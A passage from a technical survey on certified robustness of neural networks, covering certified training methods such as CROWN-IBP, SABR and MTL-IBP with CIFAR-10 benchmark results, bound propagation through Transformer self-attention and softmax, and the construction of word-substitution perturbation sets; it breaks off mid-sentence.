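CROWN-IBP computes the $L_j$ with the IBP+backward hybrid. A second weight, β, mixes these linear bounds with interval bounds on the same margins. In the version that Xu and colleagues used, β falls from 1 to 0 as ε grows, so the tighter linear bounds mainly help early in training, and the last phase is pure IBP training.

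Xu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on clean images for 200 epochs, then increased ε over 800 epochs, exponentially for the first 40 per cent and linearly afterwards. They then trained with pure IBP for about 1,000 more epochs. The final ε was 10 per cent larger than the ε used in testing.

Because the cost of the backward pass grows with the number of classes, Xu and colleagues introduced loss fusion, which treats the loss as part of the computational graph. Write

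$$S(x)=1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-m_j(x)},\qquad \mathrm{CE}(x)=\log S(x).$$

S(x) is a single number, so the factor for the number of classes disappears. The verifier bounds each exponential from above by its chord, carries the sum back to the input and takes the logarithm of the result. If $\overline S$ is the upper bound obtained in this way, then

$$\max_{x\in S}\mathrm{CE}(x)\;\le\;\log\overline S\;\le\;\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-L_j}\Bigr),$$

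where the S under the maximum is still the perturbation set. The theorem in the main text of the paper calls the middle quantity a lower bound on the sum of exponentials. This is a slip, because a lower bound on the sum puts no ceiling on the loss. The proof in the paper's appendix correctly uses the upper bound.

A small example shows where the gain in tightness comes from. Let the two margins be 1 + x and 1 − x, with x between −1 and 1. Each margin can fall to 0, but they cannot do so at the same x. Bounding them separately gives log 3 ≈ 1.10. The chords are

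$$e^{-(1+x)}\le 0.135+0.432(1-x),\qquad e^{-(1-x)}\le 0.135+0.432(1+x).$$

When we add them, x cancels, so the sum of exponentials is at most 2.135 and the loss is at most 0.76. The loss reaches this bound at x = 1 and x = −1, so the bound is the exact worst case.

The second inequality assumes that both approaches use the same ranges for the margins, but in practice the ranges differ. Loss fusion gets the ranges for the chords from intervals, whereas CROWN-IBP without fusion gets the $L_j$ from the tighter backward pass. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the fused bound may therefore not be the tighter one.

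Loss fusion clearly reduces computation. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a seven-layer network took 98 seconds per epoch with loss fusion and 4,344 without it, when each method used the largest batch of images that fitted into memory. With equal batch sizes, training with loss fusion still took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training. This rose to 3.7 to 9.4 times with the largest possible batches, because ordinary training gains more from the spare memory.

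Loss fusion made it possible to train with linear bounds on datasets with many classes. The results from 2020 were:

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | seven layers, IBP only | 57.95% | 69.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | seven layers | 53.71% | 66.62% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | WideResNet | 72.18% | 84.14% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | WideResNet | 83.77% | 91.27% |

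Verified error is 100 per cent minus certified accuracy. The verified error of 66.62 per cent on CIFAR-10 was the lowest published at the time. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the network was certified on fewer than 9 per cent of the test images. Xu and colleagues verified all these networks using only interval bounds, so a stronger verifier might have certified somewhat more images.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

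Methods that use tight relaxations throughout training usually do worse than plain IBP, although one would expect tighter bounds to train better networks. The 2020 results don't contradict this, because those networks finished with pure IBP training. When Mao and colleagues tuned both methods, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion certified 57.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, against 56.0 for IBP. At 8/255 it certified 32.6 per cent, against 35.3 for IBP.

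Some researchers attribute the problem to the optimisation. Lee and others argued in 2021 that tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth. Jovanović and others added in 2022 that the loss can be discontinuous and overly sensitive to the weights. CROWN's smaller-area rule shows how a discontinuity can arise. For a ReLU whose input ranges over [−10, u], the rule gives the lower bounding line a slope of 0 if u is 9.99 and a slope of 1 if u is 10. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the line's lowest value from 0 to −10, while interval bounds give a lower limit of 0 in both cases. Such jumps can disrupt gradient descent, which relies on small steps having small effects.

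The other account is that IBP training changes the weights so that intervals, which are loose on an ordinary network, become much tighter. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* measures this by propagation tightness, the radius of the tightest possible output interval divided by the radius that interval propagation gives. In the earlier example with a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, the sum a + b has a tightness of 2/4, or 0.5. The tightness would be 1 if no terms cancelled. Because training changes the tightness, a comparison of relaxations on an ordinary network is a poor guide to how they will compare after training.

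The two accounts are compatible, and the second also partly explains the loss of accuracy, because keeping intervals tight rules out many useful combinations of weights. Mao and colleagues found that, at small ε, the methods with the highest certified accuracy produced networks with the lowest propagation tightness, which was close to zero for the best method. At large ε, they found no clear relation between certified accuracy and tightness. A training method for small ε should therefore constrain the weights less than IBP does and leave more of the proof to branch and bound.

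### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

Newer training methods combine interval bounds with an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly moves the input in a direction that raises the loss and returns it to the perturbation set whenever it leaves.

SABR, published in 2023, first uses PGD to find an adversarial input. It then propagates intervals from a small box around that input, kept inside the perturbation set, with radius λε for λ between 0 and 1. Smaller boxes reduce interval error but leave most of the set out of the calculation.

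MTL-IBP, from 2024, computes both losses and averages them:

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{CE}(x_{\mathrm{adv}})+w\,\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-L_j}\Bigr),$$

where $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the input that PGD found. At w = 0 this is adversarial training and at w = 1 it is IBP. De Palma calls a loss expressive if a parameter moves it continuously between these two ends. STAPS divides the network instead. It uses intervals for the first part, starting from a small box like SABR's, and an attack for the rest, so that the overestimate and the underestimate partly cancel.

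For intermediate settings, none of these losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier computes them after training.

The most recent methods add a teacher, a network already trained adversarially. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to reproduce the values that enter the teacher's last layer. AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces the attack term of MTL-IBP with one that trains the network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image. In its tests on Tiny ImageNet, lowering the interval weight from 0.05 at first raised both clean and certified accuracy, but below a certain point certified accuracy collapsed.

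### Comparable results on CIFAR-10

Published figures are hard to compare because researchers used different training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one library and tuned them systematically. IBP's certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 2/255 rose from the published 52.9 per cent to 56.0 per cent, and MTL-IBP's lead over it shrank from 10.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

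The table gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent. The figures for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP come from this benchmark, and the others come from the comparison in the AD-CERT paper. All the networks except SortNet have the same seven-layer design.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
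| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.59 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

At 2/255, the newer methods gain about nine points of certified accuracy and more than ten points of clean accuracy over IBP. At 8/255, the best ReLU network certifies only about half a point more than IBP, and 2.5 points more than the 2020 result of 33.4 per cent. SortNet does much better at 8/255 because of its architecture. None of its outputs can change by more than the largest change to any single input value, so a margin above 2ε certifies the prediction without bound propagation.

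Small differences in the table mean little, because the benchmark and the AD-CERT paper used different verifiers and results depend heavily on tuning. When the AD-CERT paper used its own teacher and settings to retrain CC-Dist, the method certified 59.8 per cent at 2/255 instead of 64.6.

Comparing methods at one setting each can also mislead, because a developer can usually trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched 300 settings per method and benchmark, and kept those that no other setting beat on both measures. At 2/255, the search raised SABR's clean and certified accuracy by more than a point each over earlier results, and CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy by nearly six points. SABR tended to be best for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods compared, including plain IBP, had some of the best settings, and the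 differences were modest.

The study by Kaulen and colleagues also suggests that most published figures are too high. Researchers in this field commonly tune on the test set, and the study's main comparison did the same. When Kaulen and colleagues instead held out a fifth of the training images for tuning, the results were worse throughout, though some of the drop may come from training on fewer images.

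### The cost in clean accuracy

The same seven-layer design reaches 91.3 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. The best certified networks in the table have clean accuracy about 10 points lower at 2/255 and 36 points lower at 8/255. The loss is negligible on MNIST at ε = 0.1, where AD-CERT reaches 99.25 per cent clean accuracy, against 99.50 per cent with ordinary training, and 98.53 per cent certified accuracy.

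Loose bounds at verification time explain little of the remaining gap. At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network classified 36.0 per cent of images correctly under attack, and the verifier certified 35.4 per cent. At most 0.6 per cent of the images are therefore robust but uncertified, so certifying many more would require a different network.

Some images seem difficult for every training method. Mao and colleagues compared six certified MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 and found 93 of the 10,000 test images that none of the networks could certify. If the networks failed independently, the expected number would be close to zero. Another training method is therefore unlikely to help with such images.

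### Choosing ε, the schedule and the architecture

The application should determine the ε to certify, since an unnecessarily large value lowers clean accuracy. AD-CERT's clean accuracy falls by 25 points when ε increases from 2/255 to 8/255. Training with an ε slightly above the target often raises certified accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues found the ratio of training ε to target ε to be one of the most influential settings.

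They also found that many earlier studies moved to the certified loss too quickly. IBP improved when training started with more clean epochs, increased ε over a longer period and kept κ higher. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, keeping β, the weight on the linear bounds, above zero to the end helped at 2/255, but at 8/255 it had to fall almost to zero. CROWN-IBP generally did better on CIFAR-10 without loss fusion, so fusion is mainly worthwhile when there are many classes. The best schedule depends on the dataset. SABR, for example, benefited from increasing ε over a longer period on CIFAR-10 and a shorter one on Tiny ImageNet.

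The seven-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation is a sensible default architecture. In the 2020 tests on CIFAR-10, it had a lower verified error than three larger modern designs. Interval error grows exponentially with depth, so adding width is usually better than adding layers. WideResNet had the lowest verified error on Tiny ImageNet, but wider networks can make the verifier time out more often.

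A search for good settings doesn't have to run a complete verifier on every candidate. Kaulen and colleagues ranked candidates with a cascade of IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, and ran the complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, only on the best ones. On CIFAR-10, cutting α,β-CROWN's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change which settings were selected as best. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours.

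## Certifying a Transformer

The networks in the last section were mostly image classifiers built from weighted sums and ReLUs. A Transformer also contains self-attention, which multiplies uncertain quantities together and lets every position in a text affect every other. The rules for products, exponentials and reciprocals are enough to bound self-attention, but their errors compound quickly.

### Self-attention

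A text with n positions enters the network as n vectors, one for each word. An attention head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices, which gives position i a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n}e^{s_{im}}},\qquad z_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_{ij}\,v_j ,$$

where d is the number of entries in a query. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to 1. The output $z_i$ is the average of all the values under these weights.

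A Transformer layer runs several attention heads in parallel and adds the layer's input back to their combined output. It then applies a small ReLU network to each position separately. Layer normalisation, which rescales each position's vector, comes before or after these parts.

Self-attention is hard to bound for three reasons. One is the number of products in which both factors may be uncertain. Queries are multiplied by keys, and attention weights by values. A layer with 32 positions and four heads of 64 entries computes 32 × 32 × 256 products for its scores, about 262,000, and as many again for its weighted values. If only one word changes, most of the score products in the first layer are fixed, but all of them are uncertain from the second layer on.

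The softmax is also hard to bound, because its weights depend on each other. Suppose two positions both have the value 10 and their scores differ by at most 1. Each weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The output is exactly 10 because the weights add up to 1, but interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and returns [5.4, 14.6].

Finally, every output of attention depends on every position, so a backward pass through it has to keep coefficients for all pairs of positions. In a recurrent network, the output at one position depends only on the current input and the result from the previous position.

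### Bounding attention step by step

Shi and colleagues handle attention with a forward pass that computes lower and upper bounds on every quantity, each linear in the perturbed embeddings. For example, suppose a head has two positions and one-dimensional vectors. A perturbation x between −0.5 and 0.5 changes both the query and the key at position 1 to 1 + x, while the key at position 2 stays at 1. The scores are then $s_{11}=(1+x)^2$ and $s_{12}=1+x$, and the true attention weight $p_{11}$ lies between 0.44 and 0.68.

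**Queries, keys and values** are weighted sums of the layer's input, so they need no new relaxation. In the first layer, their linear bounds are exact.

**Score products.** The method bounds each product of a query entry and a key entry between two of the planes derived earlier. It then substitutes the linear bounds of the query and the key into these planes and sums the results over all entries. In the example, this puts $s_{11}$ between x + 0.75 and 2x + 1.25. The resulting range, [0.25, 2.25], is exact.

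A chord bounds each exponential from above and a tangent bounds it from below, with the point of tangency shifted left where necessary to keep the tangent positive. For $s_{11}$ the point of tangency is 1.24. At the lower end of the range, the tangent is only 0.03, while the exponential is 1.28.

Adding the bounds of the exponentials gives linear bounds on the denominator. In this example, they give a range of 1.39 to 13.97, although the denominator's true minimum is 2.93.

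**Division.** As before, the method treats the quotient as the exponential times the reciprocal of the denominator and applies the product planes. The reciprocal is at most 0.72 and the exponential at most 9.49. These limits come from opposite ends of the range of x, but the plane still gives an upper bound on $p_{11}$ close to their product, about 6.8. The lower bound is 0.007.

**Weighted values.** A last set of product planes multiplies the weights by the values, and the method adds the products over all positions.

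An attention weight can never exceed 1, so a bound of 6.8 is useless, and the last step passes the error on to the values. The bound is much tighter when the perturbation is smaller. If x may move only between −0.05 and 0.05, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.533, close to the true maximum of 0.513.

### Saving a factor of the input length

Forward mode usually gives looser bounds than backward mode, so Shi and colleagues use it only inside attention, where it reduces the number of coefficient matrices needed. In a network with m sublayers of n positions each, a purely backward method bounds every position in every sublayer in terms of every position in every earlier sublayer. This takes about m²n² coefficient matrices.

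The combined method runs backward from a neuron only to the nearest attention layer, where it substitutes the bounds from the forward pass. Between attention layers, each position depends only on itself, so the backward part needs about m²n matrices. The forward part needs about mn, because it expresses each position directly in terms of the perturbed words. The total is smaller by a factor of n if few words change, because the forward matrices grow with the number of perturbed words.

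Shi and colleagues compared the approaches on networks with hidden layers a quarter of the usual size, because the purely backward method was too slow for the full-sized ones. With one perturbed word on SST, a collection of film reviews, the average certified ℓ2 radius was:

| Method | Certified radius | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.366 | 12.6 s |
| Backward only | 0.439 | 178.8 s |
| Combined | 0.439 | 24.3 s |

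On Yelp, a dataset of business reviews, the combined method certified a radius of 0.946 and the backward method 0.947. Dropping backward mode inside attention therefore loosened the bounds very little.

### How far the certificates reached

For their main tests, Shi and colleagues trained Transformers with one, two and three layers from scratch to classify reviews as positive or negative. They took ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words from each dataset. For each word in a sentence, they searched for the largest ball around its embedding within which they could certify the prediction.

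They also computed an upper bound on the true radius by trying every word in the vocabulary at that position and recording the distance to the closest one that changed the prediction. The table gives averages for the ℓ2 distance.

| Dataset, layers | Accuracy | IBP | Linear bounds | Upper bound | Linear / upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 | 83.2% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 | 83.5% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
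| SST, 3 | 83.9% | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |
| Yelp, 1 | 91.5% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 | 91.5% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp, 3 | 91.6% | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |

Each extra layer divides the IBP radius by several hundred or more, so intervals certify practically nothing here. The linear bounds are far better but also weaken with depth. On Yelp, the certified radius at three layers is less than a sixth of the radius at one layer. The upper bound hardly changes, which suggests that most of the decline comes from looser bounds rather than less robust networks. This evidence is not conclusive, because a point that is not a word might change the prediction at a distance much smaller than the upper bound.

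The results are weaker for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, where the certified radius with three layers on SST is 13 per cent of the upper bound. When two words may change at once, in sentences of at most 16 words, the average ℓ2 radius on SST is 0.229 with one layer and 0.083 with three. There is no upper bound for this case, because trying every pair of words would take too long. The sample is only ten sentences, so the differences between layer counts are more informative than the exact values.

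Certified radii can also indicate which words matter to a prediction, since a word's radius should be small if a small change to the word might alter the prediction. Shi and colleagues tested this on 100 SST sentences with a one-layer network, after dividing each radius by the length of the word's embedding vector. SST includes human ratings of how positive or negative each word is, on a scale from 0 to 4 with 2 as neutral. The words with the smallest radii were on average 0.57 points from neutral, compared with 0.47 for the words that a gradient-based method ranked most important. The words with the largest radii were on average only 0.01 points from neutral, compared with 0.40 for the gradient method's least important words.

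### The missing term in layer normalisation

These networks differ from standard Transformers in one respect. Standard layer normalisation computes, for a vector x with D entries,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i=w_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}+b_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1D\sum_{j=1}^{D}(x_j-\mu)^2+\epsilon_s}\,,$$

where μ is the mean of the entries, w and b are learned, and $\epsilon_s$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Shi and colleagues removed σ. What is left, $w_i(x_i-\mu)+b_i$, is linear, so it adds no error of its own.

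Standard layer normalization is hard to bound tightly because computing σ involves squaring $x_j-\mu$. If the range of $x_j-\mu$ includes zero, the linear lower bound on its square is 0. If this happens for every entry, the lower bound on σ is $\sqrt{\epsilon_s}$. With $\epsilon_s=10^{-5}$ that is about 0.003, so the verifier has to allow for division by σ multiplying its bounds by more than 300.

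On SST, one-layer networks with and without σ had almost the same accuracy, 83.0 and 83.2 per cent. The average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.013 with σ and 0.454 without it, but the upper bounds also differed greatly, at 15.6 and 0.66. Because the two networks learned their embeddings separately, distances in the two may not be comparable. The ratio of certified radius to upper bound is a fairer measure, and it was 0.08 per cent with σ and 69 per cent without it.

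The change makes a network easier to certify, but it may also make the network less robust, since the closest word that changed the prediction was much farther away in the standard network. A developer who wants to certify an existing Transformer can't just delete σ, because the model's weights were trained with it.

### Tighter bounds on the softmax

The bound of 6.8 on an attention weight has a simple remedy. Dividing the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by $e^{s_{ij}}$ gives

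$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{m\ne j}e^{\,s_{im}-s_{ij}}}.$$

In this form the numerator is a constant, so no product needs to be relaxed. In the example, subtracting the linear bounds on the two scores shows that $s_{12}-s_{11}$ is between −0.75 and 0.25. The weight is therefore between 0.44 and 0.68, which is its true range.

DeepT, a verifier that Bonaert and others published in 2021, represents the possible values of the neurons as a zonotope, in which each neuron equals a central value plus multiples of shared noise symbols. In a basic zonotope, each symbol can take any value between −1 and 1. If two neurons contain the same symbol, it can cancel when the network subtracts one neuron from the other. DeepT's zonotopes can also limit the joint ℓp norm of a group of symbols, so they can represent an ℓ2 ball without enclosing it in a box.

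Every nonlinear operation adds symbols for its own error, so the number of symbols grows with depth. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepT improved speed and precision partly by reducing the number of symbols and by requiring the attention weights to add up to 1. Shi and colleagues had not used the constraint on the weights, which would have excluded the range [5.4, 14.6] in the example with two equal values.

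Both methods still replace the exponentials with lines and then the reciprocal with another line. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) first bound the whole softmax with a convex function below and a concave one above, then take a tangent plane to each. These planes are valid bounds for the same reason that tangents to single curves are.

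Their first pair of bounds keeps the sum of exponentials, or its reciprocal, as an exact curve wherever its shape allows. The second pair is based on the logarithm of the softmax, which for the first weight is

$$\log p_{1}=-\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{m\ne 1}e^{s_m-s_1}\Bigr).$$

This function is already concave in the scores, so it needs no relaxation for an upper bound. To recover $p_1$, the method applies the chord of the exponential to it. For two scores whose difference may range from −2 to 2, the formulas give the following bounds at the point where the scores are equal and the true weight is 0.5:

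| Bounds | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Lines at every step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curves from sum and reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Curves from the logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |

Wei and colleagues prove that, for any number of scores, the logarithmic upper bound is never looser than the other two. They prove the same for the lower bound only when there are two scores. With more scores, the lower bound in the second row of the table can be tighter than the one in the third.

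The gains depended on the network. On an MNIST network with attention and 98.2 per cent accuracy, the older linear bounds certified 30.0 per cent of 500 test images when each pixel could change by 5/256, while tangent planes to the best of the new bounds certified 71.6 per cent. On a sentiment Transformer with 74 per cent accuracy, the certified share rose only from 45.0 to 47.2 per cent at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and did not change at 0.02. This may be because the products, which the new bounds do not tighten, contribute more of the error in that network.

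### Blending the two product planes

Liu and colleagues improve the products instead, in a method called BuFFeT. For a query entry q between $q_L$ and $q_U$ and a key entry k between $k_L$ and $k_U$, the two lower planes are

$$L_1=k_Lq+q_Lk-q_Lk_L,\qquad L_2=k_Uq+q_Uk-q_Uk_U .$$

Shi and colleagues always use $L_1$. The larger of the two planes is a better bound at every point, but it isn't linear. Liu and colleagues write it with a ReLU and then apply the usual lower bound αz ≤ ReLU(z), with α between 0 and 1:

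$$\max(L_1,L_2)=L_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(L_2-L_1)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)L_1+\alpha L_2 .$$

The right-hand side is a single plane, with α = 0 giving $L_1$ and α = 1 giving $L_2$. The upper planes blend in the same way. Soundness also follows without the ReLU, because a weighted average of two valid lower bounds is a valid lower bound. The ReLU is useful because it turns the choice of plane into the choice of a slope, for which verifiers already have methods.

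If the network goes on to compute qk − 2q − 0.5k over the earlier ranges, q in [−1, 2] and k in [1, 3], the true minimum is −2.5. Replacing qk with either $L_1=q-k+1$ or $L_2=3q+2k-6$ gives a lower bound of −5.5. With α = 0.5, the blended plane is 2q + 0.5k − 2.5, and subtracting 2q + 0.5k leaves −2.5, the exact minimum.

BuFFeT has two ways to choose α. The simpler one, the smaller-area rule, sets α to 0 or 1 depending on whether the ReLU's input can go further below zero or above it. But the published formula computes the input's range from the ranges of q and k, and the result always runs from −(q_U − q_L)(k_U − k_L) to (q_U − q_L)(k_U − k_L). This range extends equally far on both sides of zero, so the rule always produces a tie. Its measured effect presumably comes from the program calculating the range differently or from how it handles ties.

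The other version optimises every α by gradient steps, much as α-CROWN does with the slopes of real ReLUs. It stops once the bound is positive.

Liu and colleagues compared both versions with the original planes on 1,400 tasks, 140 for each of ten models. Five models were trained on SST and five on Yelp. For each dataset, four models had one, two, three and six layers, and the fifth was TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of the language model BERT. In each task, a single word could move within an ℓ1 ball, and the verifiers searched for the largest radius they could certify.

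The methods performed almost equally with one layer, but the advantage over the baseline grew with depth. At six layers, the optimised version certified radii up to 3.6 times those of the baseline, and the rule up to 1.8 times. On TinyBERT the gain reached about 2.7 times. These are the largest gains on any task, and typical gains were smaller. The rule did worse than the baseline on a few tasks, which involved the six-layer Yelp model and TinyBERT on both datasets. The optimised version did worse on one task, with the three-layer Yelp model.

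Starting the optimiser from α = 0 and keeping the best bound found would avoid that one failure, because the result would be guaranteed to be at least as good as the baseline's at any given radius. In one of the runs that Liu and colleagues plot, the optimiser started from random values of α and took about 600 steps to overtake the baseline.

Across the ten models, the optimiser took 34 to 97 times as long as the baseline. On the six-layer SST model, finding a radius took 11 seconds with the original planes, 13 seconds with the rule and 974 seconds (about 16 minutes) with the optimiser.

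BuFFeT can also be combined with the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues, because the two methods tighten the bounds on different operations. In a small test on the three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, the lower bound on the margin improved by 1.2 per cent with the softmax bounds, 0.5 per cent with BuFFeT and 1.6 per cent with both. These improvements are modest and matter only for inputs that were already close to certification.

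### Exact answers for small models

All the methods so far can fail to certify a robust input. Liao and colleagues instead compute the exact distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction. They formulate the problem as a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints, which can represent a product of two variables without relaxing it. Binary variables indicate which side of zero each ReLU's input is on.

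The softmax does not fit into such a program, so they replace it with sparsemax, which also returns weights that add up to 1 but is piecewise linear and can make some weights exactly zero. For scores t and 0, the first weight is 0 if t is below −1, 1 if t is above 1, and (t + 1)/2 in between. Like Shi and colleagues, they also leave σ out of layer normalisation.

The application is a warning system that predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane. Its input is 14 measurements at each of ten time steps. A one-layer Transformer classified 98.3 per cent of cases correctly with sparsemax and 98.0 per cent with softmax, so the replacement did not reduce accuracy here.

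Even for this network, and with changes only to the last time step, the program had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints. Solving it took an average of 2,367 seconds on five test inputs. Two improvements reduced this to 223 seconds. One computes tighter ranges for the sparsemax outputs before the search begins. The other searches a small region around the original input first and widens it step by step, since the nearest adversarial example is often close to that input.

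An exact method can compare architectures fairly, because a difference in certified radius can't come from looser bounds. Liao and colleagues compared five Transformers with five ordinary ReLU networks of similar size, on 20 inputs each. They proved robustness at an ℓ1 distance of 0.01 in all 100 cases for the ReLU networks and in 69 of 100 for the Transformers, although the Transformers were more accurate. The networks had only about 1,600 neurons and came from a single application, so the result may not hold for larger networks or other applications.

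### What prevents larger certificates

In 2020, Shi and colleagues left out BERT because existing methods could not bound it tightly. Six years later, the largest models Liu and colleagues tested had four to six layers. The vision Transformers in the 2025 verification competition were also small, and even the best verifier could not prove all of the harder problems on them. The GPT-2 certificates described earlier cover where the model's heads attend, not what text it produces.

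The main obstacle is that errors compound from layer to layer. A plane that bounds the product of a q entry and a k entry has an average error of one quarter of the width of q's range times the width of k's range. A score in a head with 64 entries adds up 64 such products and divides by 8, so if every range has width w, the average error is 2w². For w = 0.1 this is a harmless 0.02, but for w = 2 it is 8, which becomes a factor of about 3,000 after the exponential. The resulting wide bounds become the input ranges of the next layer.

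Narrower ranges would help at every layer, and certified training can produce them. Shi and colleagues tested Transformers without such training, so their results show how the bounds behave on ordinary networks. A network trained for certification might do much better.

Long inputs cause a separate problem because the verifier needs bounds for the score of each pair of positions. A text of 32 words has 1,024 pairs, and one of 1,000 words has a million. The combined forward and backward pass also saves less as more words change, and in an image every position is perturbed from the start because every pixel may change.

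Certifying a generative model takes more work at the output. A sentiment classifier has one margin, but a model that chooses the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 49,999. If the model always picks the word with the highest score, one can certify a 100-word answer by certifying each choice in turn, with the earlier words held fixed. All 100 certificates must succeed. If the model picks words at random according to their probabilities, its answer varies even without a perturbation, so the certificate must instead limit how much the probabilities can change.

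## Certifying against changed words and characters

Most of the Transformer certificates so far cover balls around word embeddings, but an attacker can submit only actual words.

### What a ball around a word contains

Suppose that word embeddings have two coordinates, with "good" at (0, 0), "bad" at (0.3, 0) and "excellent" at (0.6, 0.8). An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.2 around "good" contains no other word, so a certificate for it doesn't cover any word substitution. A ball of radius 0.5 contains "bad" but not "excellent". A sentiment classifier certified on this ball gives the same label when "bad" replaces "good", which is probably a mistake. The ball needs a radius of at least 1 to include "excellent", and it then also includes "bad".

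Real embeddings can have the same problem, because training places words close together when they occur in similar contexts, and opposites often do.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a certified radius can relieve concern about any synonym attack within the region. The guarantee covers only synonyms whose embeddings lie inside that region, and a user would have to measure the distance to each synonym to find out which ones do. Their tests also perturb one word at a time, whereas an attacker may replace several.

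When only one word is replaced, running the network on every synonym shows exactly whether the prediction can change, so a ball isn't necessary. Proofs become useful when several words may change and there are too many combinations to try.

The same mismatch arises when a model represents a whole sentence as one vector. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call it the embedding gap. One of their examples is a system that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. They found that small balls around the vectors of known sentences were easier to verify but contained fewer new sentences of the same kind.

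Their alternative generates variants of a sentence by changing its characters, words or phrasing. It then draws a box around the embeddings of all the variants and rotates the box to fit them more closely. These boxes were easier to verify than balls and contained more new sentences. Both their size and their shape contributed to the gain.

A verified box in embedding space can contain a sentence with a different meaning. For example, a language model rephrased a message that ended by asking whether the other party was human, and produced a question about whether the other party enjoys conversation. If the embedding of that question falls inside the verified box, the certificate guarantees that the system will misclassify it. Casadio and colleagues propose reporting how often this happens alongside the share of regions verified.

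### Building substitution sets

A substitution set lists the words that may replace a given word. The perturbation set contains every sentence formed by replacing at most δ words with words from their substitution sets.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) took synonyms from PPDB, a paraphrase database, and kept those with the same part of speech as the original word. For typing errors, it allowed each character to be replaced by one neighbouring character on an American keyboard.

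Xu and colleagues chose each word's allowed replacements with a method from *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019). The candidates are the word's eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space, adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A language model then scores the sentence with each candidate, and the method drops any candidate that lowers the sentence's log-likelihood by more than 5. With natural logarithms, a replacement can therefore make the sentence up to about 148 times less probable and still be allowed.

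Neither recipe guarantees that replacements preserve the text's meaning. In one of Huang and colleagues' counterexamples, a film review's "fails loudly" becomes "fails aloud", which is not idiomatic English. The language-model check also considers one replacement at a time, so six acceptable replacements may together produce a strange sentence. According to *The King is Naked* (2021), most work on language processing defines robustness narrowly, as an unchanged prediction under minor changes to the text, and only a minority of researchers have contested this.

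Lists of nearest neighbours need not be symmetric either. "Film" may be on the list for "flick" even if "flick" is not on the list for "film". Wong and Kolter argued that a certificate at the received input rules out a successful attack, but their argument relied on distance being symmetric. With one-way lists, the original sentence may lie outside the altered sentence's perturbation set.

If a sentence has n words with k substitutes each, the number of sentences with at most δ changes is

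$$\sum_{j=0}^{\delta}\binom{n}{j}k^j .$$

For 32 words with eight substitutes each, six changes allow about 244 billion sentences. Many words have fewer acceptable substitutes, so real sets are often much smaller. Huang and colleagues report the largest set for any test sentence on SST, the film reviews, and on AG News, a collection of news articles:

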